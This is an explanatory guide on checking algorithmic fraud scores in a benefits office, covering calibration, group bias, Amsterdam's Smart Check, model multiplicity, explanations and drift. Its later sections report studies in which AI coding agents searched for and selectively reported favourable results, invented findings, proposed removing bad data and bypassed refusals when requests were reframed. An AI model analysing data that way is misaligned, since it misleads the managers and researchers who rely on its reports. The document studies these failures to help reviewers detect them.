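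Poor calibration often comes from training data in which the outcome is more common than in real life. Suppose the vendor fitted its model to equal numbers of wrongful and proper claims, but only 2% of the office's claims are wrongful. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 in the training data. To correct it, the office multiplies those odds by 2/98, which gives about 0.18, or a probability of 15.5%. A caseworker who saw the uncorrected 90% would probably think the case was almost proven. The same correction turns a score of 50% into 2%, the risk for a claim picked at random. It assumes that wrongful claims in the training data resemble the office's wrongful claims, and that the same is true of proper claims.

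### How do errors fall across groups?

Different ways of comparing a model's errors across groups can give conflicting results. Suppose 2% of claims in one group and 4% in another are wrongful, and the score has a recall of 50% and a precision of 20% in both. Out of 10,000 claims from the 2% group, it flags 100 wrongful ones and 400 of the 9,800 proper ones, a false positive rate of 4.1%. Out of 10,000 from the 4% group, it flags 200 wrongful claims and 800 of the 9,600 proper ones, a rate of 8.3%. A flag is equally likely to be correct in either group, but a proper claim is about twice as likely to be flagged in the 4% group.

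If the underlying rates differ between groups, no adjustment can give a model that still makes mistakes equal recall, equal precision and equal false positive rates across them. The office has to decide which inequality matters most. It should also check whether the underlying rates really differ, since investigators may have looked harder at one group.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had to make this decision for Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project together. The city gave them several versions of the model and ran their tests on its own data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment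 To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story of the people involved.

Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019. That year the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, in a scandal in which officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find problems in a larger share of those it did investigate. Its data scientists trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They gave it 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. They also chose a type of model whose workings people can read.

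The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients, persuaded the city to drop some features but still opposed the project. In March 2022 the council wrote that the algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model.

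| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of proper applicants wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the share of wrong flags suggests bias against Dutch ones. The measures conflict because the groups' underlying rates differ, with the figures implying that 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data deserved investigation, compared with 60% of the others. Part of that difference may come from the labels, which the city admitted were open to subjective interpretation.

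The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. The model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly selected women and Dutch nationals more often.

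To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each training record counted. Among applicants labelled as worth investigating, they gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western ones. Among the rest, they did the opposite. The refitted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

But the gap in the share of wrong flags grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often, and everyone else. Different underlying rates make it impossible to equalise every measure at once, but a developer might still narrow several gaps together, for example by repairing a faulty data field. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in concluding that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another.

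In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted Smart Check model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at identifying applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed, so that it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants.

The model produced the extra flags because its scores were too high for the threshold the city used. More than half of the training records were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed this, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean 146 women and 120 men were wrongly flagged.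 A gap at least that large would appear about one time in thirteen even if the model treated men and women equally.

It is also unclear how the city compared the model with its caseworkers. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application in parallel, but Lighthouse Reports states that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening. If it did, the city could compare the pilot only with the caseworkers' earlier performance on other applications.

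Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to test for about 12 more months, but accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

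Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that this also meant choosing a biased process. He is right, but stopping Smart Check was reasonable because the city had no evidence that it was better, and using it would have meant more investigations. It would have been even more reasonable if the city had then tried to reduce the caseworkers' bias, but it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the subject.

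The city's public description of the model does not reflect the pilot's results. The Algorithm Register entry *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists its advantages as treating groups more equally and assessing applications better than staff. An official in another city who read only that entry could easily decide to build something similar.

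### Would an equally good model have decided differently?

When Amsterdam reweighted its data, the new model flagged different people. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) use the title term for cases where several models are equally accurate but differ in their workings or predictions. Every choice in the fitting process can produce another such model, and a developer who selects on accuracy alone has no reason to prefer one to another.

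The benefits office's score is wrong about 1,000 of its 20,000 claims, or 5%. Suppose the vendor has a second model that is also wrong about 1,000. The two models agree on every claim if they make the same mistakes, but disagree on 2,000 if they have no mistakes in common, because each is then right wherever the other is wrong.

In the worst case, the two models would flag no claims in common. One could flag 200 of the wrongful claims and 800 proper ones, while the other flags the remaining 200 wrongful claims and a different 800 proper ones. Their test reports would be identical, because both would have an accuracy of 95%, a precision of 20% and a recall of 50%. Every flagged claimant could correctly point out that an equally good model would not have flagged them.

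Real models usually share many of their mistakes. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk that inmates will reoffend. They built 78 scoring systems with similar accuracy and similar differences in error between groups, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. The systems gave the features very different weights, but pairs of systems agreed about 91% of the people on average. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of the people, and most of the people they disagreed about had scores close to the threshold.

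Results varied more widely for medical images. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of several neural networks, changing only the random starting values of the last layer. The diagnosis depended on the copy in 1.2% of cases for one network that read blood cell images, and in 50% for one that read breast ultrasounds. Statistical tests almost never found a difference in accuracy between the copies, and the copies that did best on the validation data often did worse on the test data. An office therefore cannot assume that its own score is as stable as the Catalan ones. It has to ask the vendor to refit the model several times and count the claims whose result changes.

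It isn't clear whether better models will reduce disagreement between copies of a model. Black and colleagues argue that more complex models can be more accurate and still disagree more, because they are more sensitive to chance differences in training. Lockfisch and colleagues found less disagreement when a larger network was also more accurate. On breast ultrasounds, average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of cases on which every copy agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. Agreement changed little where the larger network was no more accurate.

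Two models may do equally well on the test data, but one may cope much worse when conditions change. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues call this problem "underspecification", because the developer's stated requirements do not settle how a model will behave. The remedy is to state the missing requirements and test for them. Black and colleagues see an opportunity in the choice between equally accurate models, since a developer may be able to pick one that is fairer or easier to understand.

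Legal scholars disagree about whether multiplicity wrongs anyone. Black and colleagues think it undermines the justification for an adverse decision, because the office cannot explain why it used this model and not one that would have spared the claimant. They also describe Pauline Kim's argument that nobody is entitled to have a decision-maker use one particular model, and Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's view that arbitrariness is a problem only when every decision-maker uses the same algorithm, which shuts some people out everywhere. Even this narrower concern applies to benefits claimants, because they have only one office to apply to, whereas a rejected borrower can try another bank.

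Singh and Castillo suggest giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the equally good models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the person who bears the burden. This cut the false positive rate from 43.0% to 27.8% compared with single scoring systems fitted for accuracy alone, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. The good results may not carry over to other settings, because the training data for releases from 2015 to 2018 contained only people who had reoffended. This probably made the models overestimate risk, and taking the lowest score partly offsets that.

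A benefits office could adopt a similar rule and flag only the claims that every candidate model flags. With the two extreme models above, it would flag nobody. Lockfisch and colleagues prefer to send cases to a human expert when the models disagree. This is sensible, but models can agree and still be wrong. In the Lockfisch experiments, every copy misdiagnosed some of the same images.

### Does the explanation describe what the model does?

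Vendors often supply an explanation with each score. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) distinguish interpretable models, which people can follow directly, from opaque models explained by a second, simpler model. The second model imitates the opaque model's outputs but does not describe how the opaque model calculates them, or how claims work in the world.

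LIME, a well-known program of this kind, explains one prediction at a time. It creates many variations on the case, records the opaque model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to these outputs, counting the variations closest to the original most heavily. It then presents the formula's weights as the explanation.

A weighted sum can misrepresent how an opaque model works. Suppose the model outputs 1, flagging a claim, only if the claimant has recently moved house and is asking for a large amount, and otherwise outputs 0. If a program explains the model by fitting a weighted sum equally to all four combinations of these facts, the sum adds 0.5 for moving house and 0.5 for a large claim. A claimant would conclude that moving house counts against people on its own, but in the model it makes no difference unless the claim is also large. If the program gives less weight to claims unlike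 the flagged one, each contribution rises towards 1. Mathematics alone cannot determine which version is right, because somebody has to choose how much weight similar claims get.

Babic and Cohen therefore object that such explanations are not unique, do not give the actual reasons for a decision and come only after it. They call the programs "insincere-by-design". The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had argued similarly in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. If an explanation always matched the opaque model, that model would be unnecessary; otherwise, the explanation is sometimes wrong.

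Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Babic and Cohen think the most accurate algorithm is sometimes impossible to interpret, and that decision-makers should acknowledge this trade-off instead of pretending that an explanation removes it. The Catalan results support Rudin for at least one kind of decision. A simple scoring system had a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of reoffenders and of non-reoffenders it classified correctly) of 70.0%, while a complex model that an outside audit had recommended reached 70.7%. But RisCanvi uses 43 meaningful facts about each person, and a system this simple is unlikely to do as well on the pixels of a scan.

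Defenders of after-the-fact explanations can point to faults that these explanations have exposed. LIME's developers used it to show that the classifier for wolves and huskies was relying on snow. An explanation used this way doesn't have to be exact, because it only has to show developers where to look. Huang and Grote report that some philosophers regard explanations as this kind of sanity check, though they think cleaner data and checks for unfamiliar cases are often more efficient.

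Counterfactual explanations avoid part of Babic and Cohen's criticism. They tell a person what change would have led to a different result, such as an income $5,000 higher. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed them to explain decisions without explaining the model's internal workings. Huang and Grote note that they take little effort to produce, work with any model and are easy for most people to understand. Because a program can find them by running the actual model on altered cases, they can be exactly true of that model. In the invented example, the claimant would not have been flagged if they had not moved house.

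A smaller claim would also have avoided it, so the explanation is still not unique, and the office can choose which version to send. After-the-fact explanations are therefore more useful for finding faults than for giving a claimant the reason for a decision, although Huang and Grote also conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in the data or the computation.

The office can test the explanations it receives. If one attributes a score to the change of address, the office can alter that field, run the model again and see whether the score changes. It should be wary if a vendor says the explanations match the model 95% of the time. The office's score flags only 1,000 of 20,000 claims, so a formula that never flagged anybody would also match it 95% of the time. The vendor should report how often the explanations match the model among flagged claims.

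An interpretable model is easier to check, but it still needs testing. Smart Check's bias reversed in live use, and no one had predicted this from the model, even though people could read how each feature affected the scores.

### When will it stop working?

A model that passes all these checks can still get worse later. Drift is a change in a model's performance caused by changes in the cases or in how people record them. In a benefits office, a new eligibility rule, a redesigned form or a recession that brings in different claimants could cause it.

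The way staff respond to a model can also change its measured performance. In Wong and colleagues' study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompted a doctor to order both, a false alarm could be recorded as a case, and the model would look more accurate than it was. Recorded sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. The office has the same problem if its investigators know which claims scored highest, because they may examine those claims more closely.

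The office would notice a large drop in precision sooner than a small one. Suppose it investigates 100 flagged claims a month. At 20% precision, it should find about 20 wrongful claims, but by chance it could easily find anywhere from 12 to 28. If precision fell to 10%, the office would probably notice within a month or two. If it fell only to 17%, the office would need around 1,000 investigations, or ten months' work, to be fairly confident that anything had changed. Recall could fall without affecting precision, for instance if a new kind of wrongful claim appeared that the score never flagged. The office would notice this only if it kept investigating a random sample of unflagged claims.

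An update from the vendor creates a new model, even if the product's name stays the same, so the office should repeat its tests before using the new version. Updates also affect people who have acted on an earlier explanation. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) points out that advice based on one version may no longer work under the next, in which case the effort of following it is wasted.

Organisations can be slow to replace a weak model. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model, four years after the critical study and almost three years after Epic released the model's successor. The office should decide before launch which results would make it stop using the score, and who has the authority to switch it off. Amsterdam had said it would judge Smart Check on bias and on whether it outperformed caseworkers. When the pilot failed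 on both counts, the city ended it within months.

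## Reviewing analyses carried out by AI agents

A year after it starts using the score, the benefits office wants to know whether overpayments have fallen as a result. A staff member gives the question and the payment records to an AI agent, a program built on a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the results and chooses what to try next. Fifteen minutes later the agent produces a tidy report concluding that the score has cut overpayments by £14 per claim. A manager now has to decide whether to renew the vendor's contract.

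In a survey from early 2026, 20% of quantitative social scientists and 39% of economists regularly used coding agents (cited in Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, *Inference After Coding Agents*, 2026).

All the office's questions about the vendor's fitting process also apply to the agent's report. An agent can try a hundred versions of an analysis in minutes, and the manager sees only the one it reports. Trying that many used to take weeks of skilled work, which limited how many versions anyone tried.

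### Opposite conclusions from the same data

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents four questions on which human researchers disagree: whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. Each question came with one dataset. In a short paragraph, the researchers told each agent that it was a scientist with a particular view on the question, and they gave half the agents on each question the opposing view. They instructed every agent to analyse the data rigorously and told none to aim for a particular result.

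Each agent fitted ten specifications (versions of the statistical analysis) in each of ten rounds, logging the results and using them to plan the next round. It then picked one of its 100 specifications as its finding. The 20 agents assigned to each view on each question produced 160 final analyses in total. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

The two camps reached different conclusions on all four questions. Agents with pro-immigration views tended to find that immigration raises support for welfare, while those with anti-immigration views tended to find that immigration lowers it. Forty-two human teams with known views had already analysed the same data. For each percentage point added to the immigrant share of the population, the human camps' estimates of the change in welfare support differed by 2.8 points on average, while the agents' estimates differed by 2.0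 points.

The researchers also shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, so any remaining link with welfare attitudes was due to chance. The camps still disagreed by 0.8 points. No real effect could explain that gap, so it must have come from the agents' choices. The disagreement also persisted when the researchers used an AI model from another developer and when they made every agent estimate the same quantity.

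### What the reviewers could not see

A competent reader may find nothing wrong with either side's reports. Miao and colleagues had an AI reviewer from a different developer judge all 160 analyses. It passed 137 of them (86%), with similar rates for the opposing sides. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields then judged a sample of 40, with three reviewers for each analysis. A majority of the three passed 31 of the 40 (78%).

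The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, so a pass from one of them means less than a pass from the panel. More importantly, they saw only a summary of each analysis, covering the outcome, sample, controls and statistical method, which is roughly what a published article provides. They did not see the other 99 specifications. They were also instructed not to treat a different defensible choice as a mistake. They were therefore judging whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis, and in most cases one could. They could not tell from the summary whether the agent had chosen the analysis because of its result.

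The experiment therefore shows only that experts cannot spot selective reporting from a description of the chosen analysis, not that they are bad at spotting it in general. The manager with the £14 report also has only such a description to go on.

### How belief shaped the search

The agents logged every specification, so Miao and colleagues could trace how the disagreement grew. In the first round, the two camps got nearly identical results. The gap then widened as each agent reacted to what it had found, which the researchers call exploration. It widened again through selection, when agents chose a final specification whose result suited their assigned view better than their average tenth-round result did. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

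Two agents' notes show how exploration went wrong. Both had run a simple analysis and found a slightly negative link between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent recorded this as consistent evidence. The pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and decided to adjust for them. Either response is reasonable, and human analysts routinely make both, but each agent questioned the result only when it went against the agent's position.

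The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Analyses of the number of immigrants living in a country leaned strongly towards negative conclusions, while analyses of the number of recent arrivals leaned towards positive ones. The pro-immigration agents used recent arrivals more often. Banning selection among the finished analyses would not have stopped this, because the set of analyses to choose from was already lopsided.

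### How much encouragement does an agent need?

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested different degrees of pressure on AI agents in 4,946 runs, using four language models and three datasets, one of which was the red-card data that 29 human teams had analysed. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible, told others that it was plausible, and gave others a neutral description. They told another group to look for supporting evidence, and encouraged the most extreme group to keep searching until it found some. Between the most sceptical and the most extreme framing, the share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported rose by 34 percentage points on one dataset and 66 on another.

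Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, which seems to conflict with the results on immigration and coffee. The prompts probably explain much of the apparent conflict. Miao and colleagues' agents had to recall their perspective before every round, were allowed to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible, and had to produce 100 specifications to choose from. An official who mentions once that the score seems to be working is closer to calling the hypothesis plausible, while one who keeps sending the agent back for another look is closer to Miao and colleagues' prompts.

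An agent may report a false finding even when the user hasn't stated a belief about the result. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding, a request a busy manager could easily make. The agents reported statistically significant results between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas a valid test would have done so 5% of the time.

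*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps a company's staff run experiments on its products. The staff wanted positive results, and in a number of sessions the agent suggested removing data from days that had gone badly. Built-in refusals offer limited protection. In an experiment described in *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), agents refused direct requests for significant results as misconduct, but searched systematically for them when the request was framed as a way of reporting uncertainty.

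### The m-value

When nobody can see the other analyses an agent might have reported, one remedy is to generate them. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for "multiverse value", which is the chance that a randomly drawn analysis path would give a result as extreme as the reported one, or more so. An analysis path is one complete set of choices from raw data to result. Unlike a p-value, which is based on hypothetical new data and a fixed analysis, an m-value is based on alternative analyses of the same data.

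To calculate it, take the share of paths whose results are at or above the claim and the share at or below it, and double the smaller share:

m = 2 × min(share at or above the claim, share at or below it)

Because of the doubling, an m-value of 0.05 marks the edge of the most extreme 5% of results, with 2.5% at each end. If the reported path were drawn at random, its m-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a very low value suggests that the claim was not a typical draw.

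In Agentic Bootstrap, agents with opposing views, and some with none, analyse the same data and log every specification. A reviewing agent removes specifications with major errors, and the rest form the reference distribution. For the question of how immigration affects support for welfare, this left 4,392 specifications, 71% of them with negative estimates. The middle 95% ranged from strong evidence that immigration reduces support to statistically significant evidence that it increases support. In terms of effect size, this range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's own margin of error. The reported cost of about $100 is the price of 60 agent runs, so it seems to exclude the review.

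Suppose the benefits office does the same and ends up with 200 acceptable analyses of its payment records. Six of them, or 3%, find a reduction of £14 or more. The m-value is twice that share, 0.06. The claim is therefore close to the limit of what the data can support, though the m-value is not below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

Suppose that half of the 200 analyses compare the office with its own previous year, and half compare it with a neighbouring office that has no score. All six large reductions come from the year-on-year comparisons. The m-value then depends on how often the agents choose each comparison.

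| Analyses that use the previous year | Analyses finding £14 or more | m-value |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 6% | 0.12 |
| Half | 3% | 0.06 |
| One in five | 1.2% | 0.024 |

Every row has the same claim and the same payment records. Nobody knows the right proportion, because there is no population of all reasonable analyses to sample from. Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value is defined only relative to a declared set of paths.

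They found that the choice of model made little difference on the immigration question. When they rebuilt the reference distribution with another developer's agents, 93% of the human teams' analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 line. This may not hold for other questions. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large investment fund. One was about the yearly trend in trading volume, which agents could measure in shares or in dollars. The median estimate was growth of 5.8% a year. Of 35 agents built on OpenAI's models, 34 counted shares, which tends to give a decline, and the one that used dollars found growth of 5.8%. A claim of 5.8% growth would have an m-value close to 1 against the Claude agents' estimates but about 0.06 against the OpenAI agents' estimates, assuming that the other 34 OpenAI estimates were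 all lower.

Agents can also miss an approach altogether. All 150 of the Claude agents fitted a straight-line trend, and none used the year-on-year comparison that 58% of human teams chose for similar questions, although the task's wording may have steered the agents. Giving agents a list of choices to vary does not guarantee that the list covers every relevant choice. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that a third of the 1,120 analytic decisions Bertran and colleagues extracted from one set of AI analyses fitted none of the 21 prepared categories.

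Biased exploration creates the opposite risk. If the agents that build the reference set search hard for large reductions, they will find many, and a selected claim of £14 will look ordinary by comparison. Including agents with opposing views helps, but only with biases that someone anticipated.

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams, and 13.5% fell below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws. Among the statistically significant analyses, 40% did. They interpret this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. It may be, but the teams supplied about 21 analyses each, so they were not reporting only a single favourite. About a fifth of the analyses also used types of model that the agents never tried, so some human results could be unusual because the methods were. A low m-value gives the office a reason to ask why the agent chose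 this analysis, but there may be a good answer, and the m-value does not measure the probability that the claim is false.

### Fix the specification before the agent sees the results

The office can prevent much of the problem by specifying the analysis before the agent opens the records. For the overpayment question, it would write down the comparison, outcome, period, exclusions and method for calculating uncertainty. Gunsilius and colleagues agree that a full specification removes this kind of selection, but point out that it also gives up the flexibility that makes agents useful. An agent that must follow the plan might not report that a form changed in March. The office can also let the agent explore, provided the report keeps those findings separate and presents them as suggestions to test later.

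A dated plan proves little if somebody could have tried the analysis first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) raises this problem for research that uses language models, because anyone can run an available model repeatedly and then preregister the version that worked. It proposes preregistering for a model that does not exist yet. The office can apply the same idea more simply by writing the plan for next quarter's payments, although this delays the analysis by three months.

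Plans also leave gaps. Bertran and colleagues suggest measuring these gaps by giving many agents the written specification and seeing how much their results still differ. When they did this with one human team's account of its red-card analysis, the agents' estimates clustered around the team's own. If the office's plan produced a wide spread, it would need to be more specific. A specific plan can still set out the wrong comparison, and then every agent will repeat the mistake.

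### Keep the prompts, the code and the discarded results

An AI agent's written report is a poor record of what the agent did. Balaji and colleagues compared the code and the written reports of 204 AI analyses of the red-card data. From the reports alone, they could recover about 64% of the decisions in the code, compared with 53% for human teams' reports. Between 7% and 9% of decisions did not appear in the text, and the reports presumably described many others too vaguely to identify.

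A full transcript can expose problems that a report would not. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found that some agents had invented their results and others had recalled the published answer instead of analysing the data. They therefore gave an AI auditor each run's whole transcript, including code and intermediate output. It rejected 23% of runs with neutral instructions and more than half of those told to seek supporting evidence. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between results under the different instructions but did not close it. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, where reviewers had only summaries, analyses from the opposing camps passed equally often. The two experiments are not fully comparable, because agents openly told to search for support are easier to catch than agents that only have a preference.

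The record needs to include the prompts because they can determine the answer. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) warns that a researcher's stated expectation could shape an agent's work, and Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their exact prompts alongside code and data. Follow-up messages are prompts too, so the office should keep all of them, including "Are you sure?", which people are more likely to send after a disappointing result.

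Storing all this costs little, but reading it takes time, since a single run may contain 100 specifications. The company with the product experiments now audits completed sessions for warning signs, such as searches across several outcomes or time periods, exclusions proposed after the results were known, and experiments that staff extended after looking at the results. The benefits office could do the same and have a person read only the flagged sessions. Its logs would still not include sessions that someone ran on a personal account and abandoned. If a manager ran the agent five times and submitted only the best session, the log of that session could be complete and accurate without showing the other four.

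### Run the analysis again

Rerunning the agent's saved code costs almost nothing, but it confirms only that the code produces the reported number. Starting new agents from the original prompt is more informative because it shows whether they would make the same choices. Twenty new runs would cost around $34 at Miao and colleagues' prices. If twelve of them find no reduction, the manager learns that the £14 figure depends on choices the agent could easily have made differently.

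Gunsilius and colleagues correct an agent's reported p-value by rerunning the agent. They first run its chosen analysis on many random subsets of the data and divide the subsets into two groups: those with a p-value at least as low as the reported one, and those with a higher one. They then start the agent afresh on some subsets from each group and count how often it chooses the same analysis. If it does so more often in the first group, it was choosing the analysis partly based on the result.

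Suppose the agent reported a p-value of 0.03, and that it chooses the same analysis on 60% of the favourable subsets but only 20% of the others. The corrected p-value is

(0.03 × 0.6) ÷ (0.03 × 0.6 + 0.97 × 0.2) ≈ 0.085

so the result is no longer significant at the 5% level. If the agent had chosen the analysis equally often in both piles, the p-value would have stayed at 0.03.

Real agents differ in how much their choice of analysis depends on the result. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, one model was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result was favourable, while another settled on the same specification every time. On the immigration data, a third model tried to restrain its own search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant. An agent's assurance that it did not search for a particular result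 is therefore weak evidence.

The method has limits that matter to an office. It requires many agent runs, and an agent can take vastly longer to choose an analysis than to carry it out. It assumes that the agent describes its own work accurately and that the records are independent of one another. It also covers only the agent's choices, so replaying the agent from the final prompt would not reveal that a manager had changed the question after seeing the first result.

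If every run searches for the best result, agreement between reruns is no more reassuring than a vendor's similar figures from several agencies. Biau considers ten yes-or-no choices, which make 1,024 possible analyses. Someone who always picks the most favourable will overstate the effect by 2.5 standard errors on average, a standard error being the typical size of a chance error. With no real effect, the result would still pass the usual 5% threshold about four times in five. Biau's model gives the search an unusual amount of freedom, because reversing all ten choices completely reverses the error, and real analyses have more in common than that. The safest rerun for the office is to apply the one analysis behind the £14, unchanged, to payments made since, which needs the least computing but takes the longest in practice.

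### Have a different agent check the work

Gao and Xiao had other AI systems review the analyses of their 150 agents. Each agent first worked alone, then received written reviews and revised its analysis. The reviews led 42% of the agents to change how they measured something, but the spread of results barely changed because the revisions went in all directions.

The agents then saw the five top-rated reports, and within some groups the spread fell by 80% to 99%. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had measured shares switched to dollars. They were copying the examples and had no analytical reason to switch, so the smaller spread did not show progress. An office that shows its checking agent the first agent's conclusion may also get agreement that comes from copying. In trial runs without technical barriers, agents found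 and copied one another's files.

Checking worked much better when the checker had a narrow job. For a second part of the study, Gao and Xiao built a system to reanalyse ten published papers. One agent lists the possible choices, a second decides which are defensible before anyone has seen an estimate, a third writes the code and a fourth compares that code with the approved list, so no agent checks its own work. The code reviews found five problems serious enough to make results untrustworthy and about 40 other major ones. Two of the problems would have produced plausible numbers. One agent had labelled an invalid procedure as a randomization test, and another had built a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none, that was contaminated by the real effect.

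The agents' work cost between $28 and $96 per paper, with a median of $56, not including the cost of the people who set the scope and reviewed the configuration. A separate checker finds mistakes, but it cannot determine which of two defensible analyses the office should believe, and a checker built on a model similar to the agents' may miss the same mistakes they do. The office should use a different developer's model for the checking and have someone who knows benefits administration review the list of choices.

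### Report the spread of results

If several analyses are defensible, the manager needs to know how their results differ. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports such differences on a large scale. Its AI agents reanalysed 324 finance and accounting papers that each used one of 13 events, such as a change in trading rules, to estimate an effect. They tried 62,409 specifications, and fixed the method of statistical inference for each paper before estimating any alternative.

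The agents reproduced 42% of the main estimates used to claim an effect in a particular direction. On average, 68% of a paper's defensible specifications showed an effect in the direction the paper claimed, but only 25% also met a lenient threshold for statistical significance. In 50 of 306 papers, a single choice determined whether the claim held.

These results do not establish that most of these papers are wrong, because some reproductions may have failed only because the original data were out of reach. The agents found the authors' data or code for only 20 of the 324, and for 77 they had to substitute different data for at least one source. Among the claims they did reproduce, the paper's own specification supported the claim in 81% of cases under the agents' method of inference. When the agents changed one choice, an average of 64% of specifications still supported the claim, and when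 they changed three or more, 47% did.

Gao and Xiao also warn against expecting a sound result to hold under every specification. A true effect can disappear under some defensible choices because they add noise or measure something slightly different. If readers demanded that a result pass every check, authors would have a reason to report only the checks that passed. An office that automatically rejected any analysis with mixed results would create the same incentive.

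A useful report on the vendor's score might state that 140 of the 200 acceptable analyses found some reduction in overpayments, but only six found one as large as £14, and all six compared the office with its own previous year. The manager could then ask whether that comparison makes sense. Someone in the office will know whether a new eligibility rule took effect during the year, in which case the comparison mixes the rule's effect with the score's.

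## What a person reviewing an individual decision needs to see

A caseworker who opens one of the 1,000 flagged claims sees a file, a score and perhaps a list of the features that raised the score. Many policies on automated decisions rely on the caseworker to catch mistakes.

### What one file can show

A wrong fact is the easiest error to catch. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, a mortgage applicant whom a bank's system rejects because her debts look too high for her income. The figure may be out of date or mistyped. A counterfactual explanation would expose the error only if it happened to name a limit that she knew she already met. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank ask applicants to confirm its records and then run the application again. A benefits office could do the same by phone before it stops a payment.

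A reviewer can also notice that a case is unusual. In another of their examples, a hospital's model rates Yaojun, a vegan, at high risk of chronic fatigue because vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron. Even if the model is right about 95% of patients, there is good reason to think it is wrong about Yaojun, and a doctor who talks to the patient is well placed to see that.

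A reviewer cannot detect a bad label or a biased sample by reading one file, however carefully. In the two invented districts, the model rated northern claims as five times as risky as southern ones only because the northern branch had investigated more of them. A caseworker reviewing a northern claim would find the facts correct and the score properly calculated. Nothing in the file would show that an otherwise identical southern claim scored much lower.

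Faults can also go unnoticed because many people share the work. Suppose 20 caseworkers divide the 1,000 flags between them, and a faulty address field caused 60 of the mistaken ones. Each caseworker will correct 40 mistaken flags, of which only about three come from the address field. Someone who collected the reasons for every correction would see 60 with the same cause.

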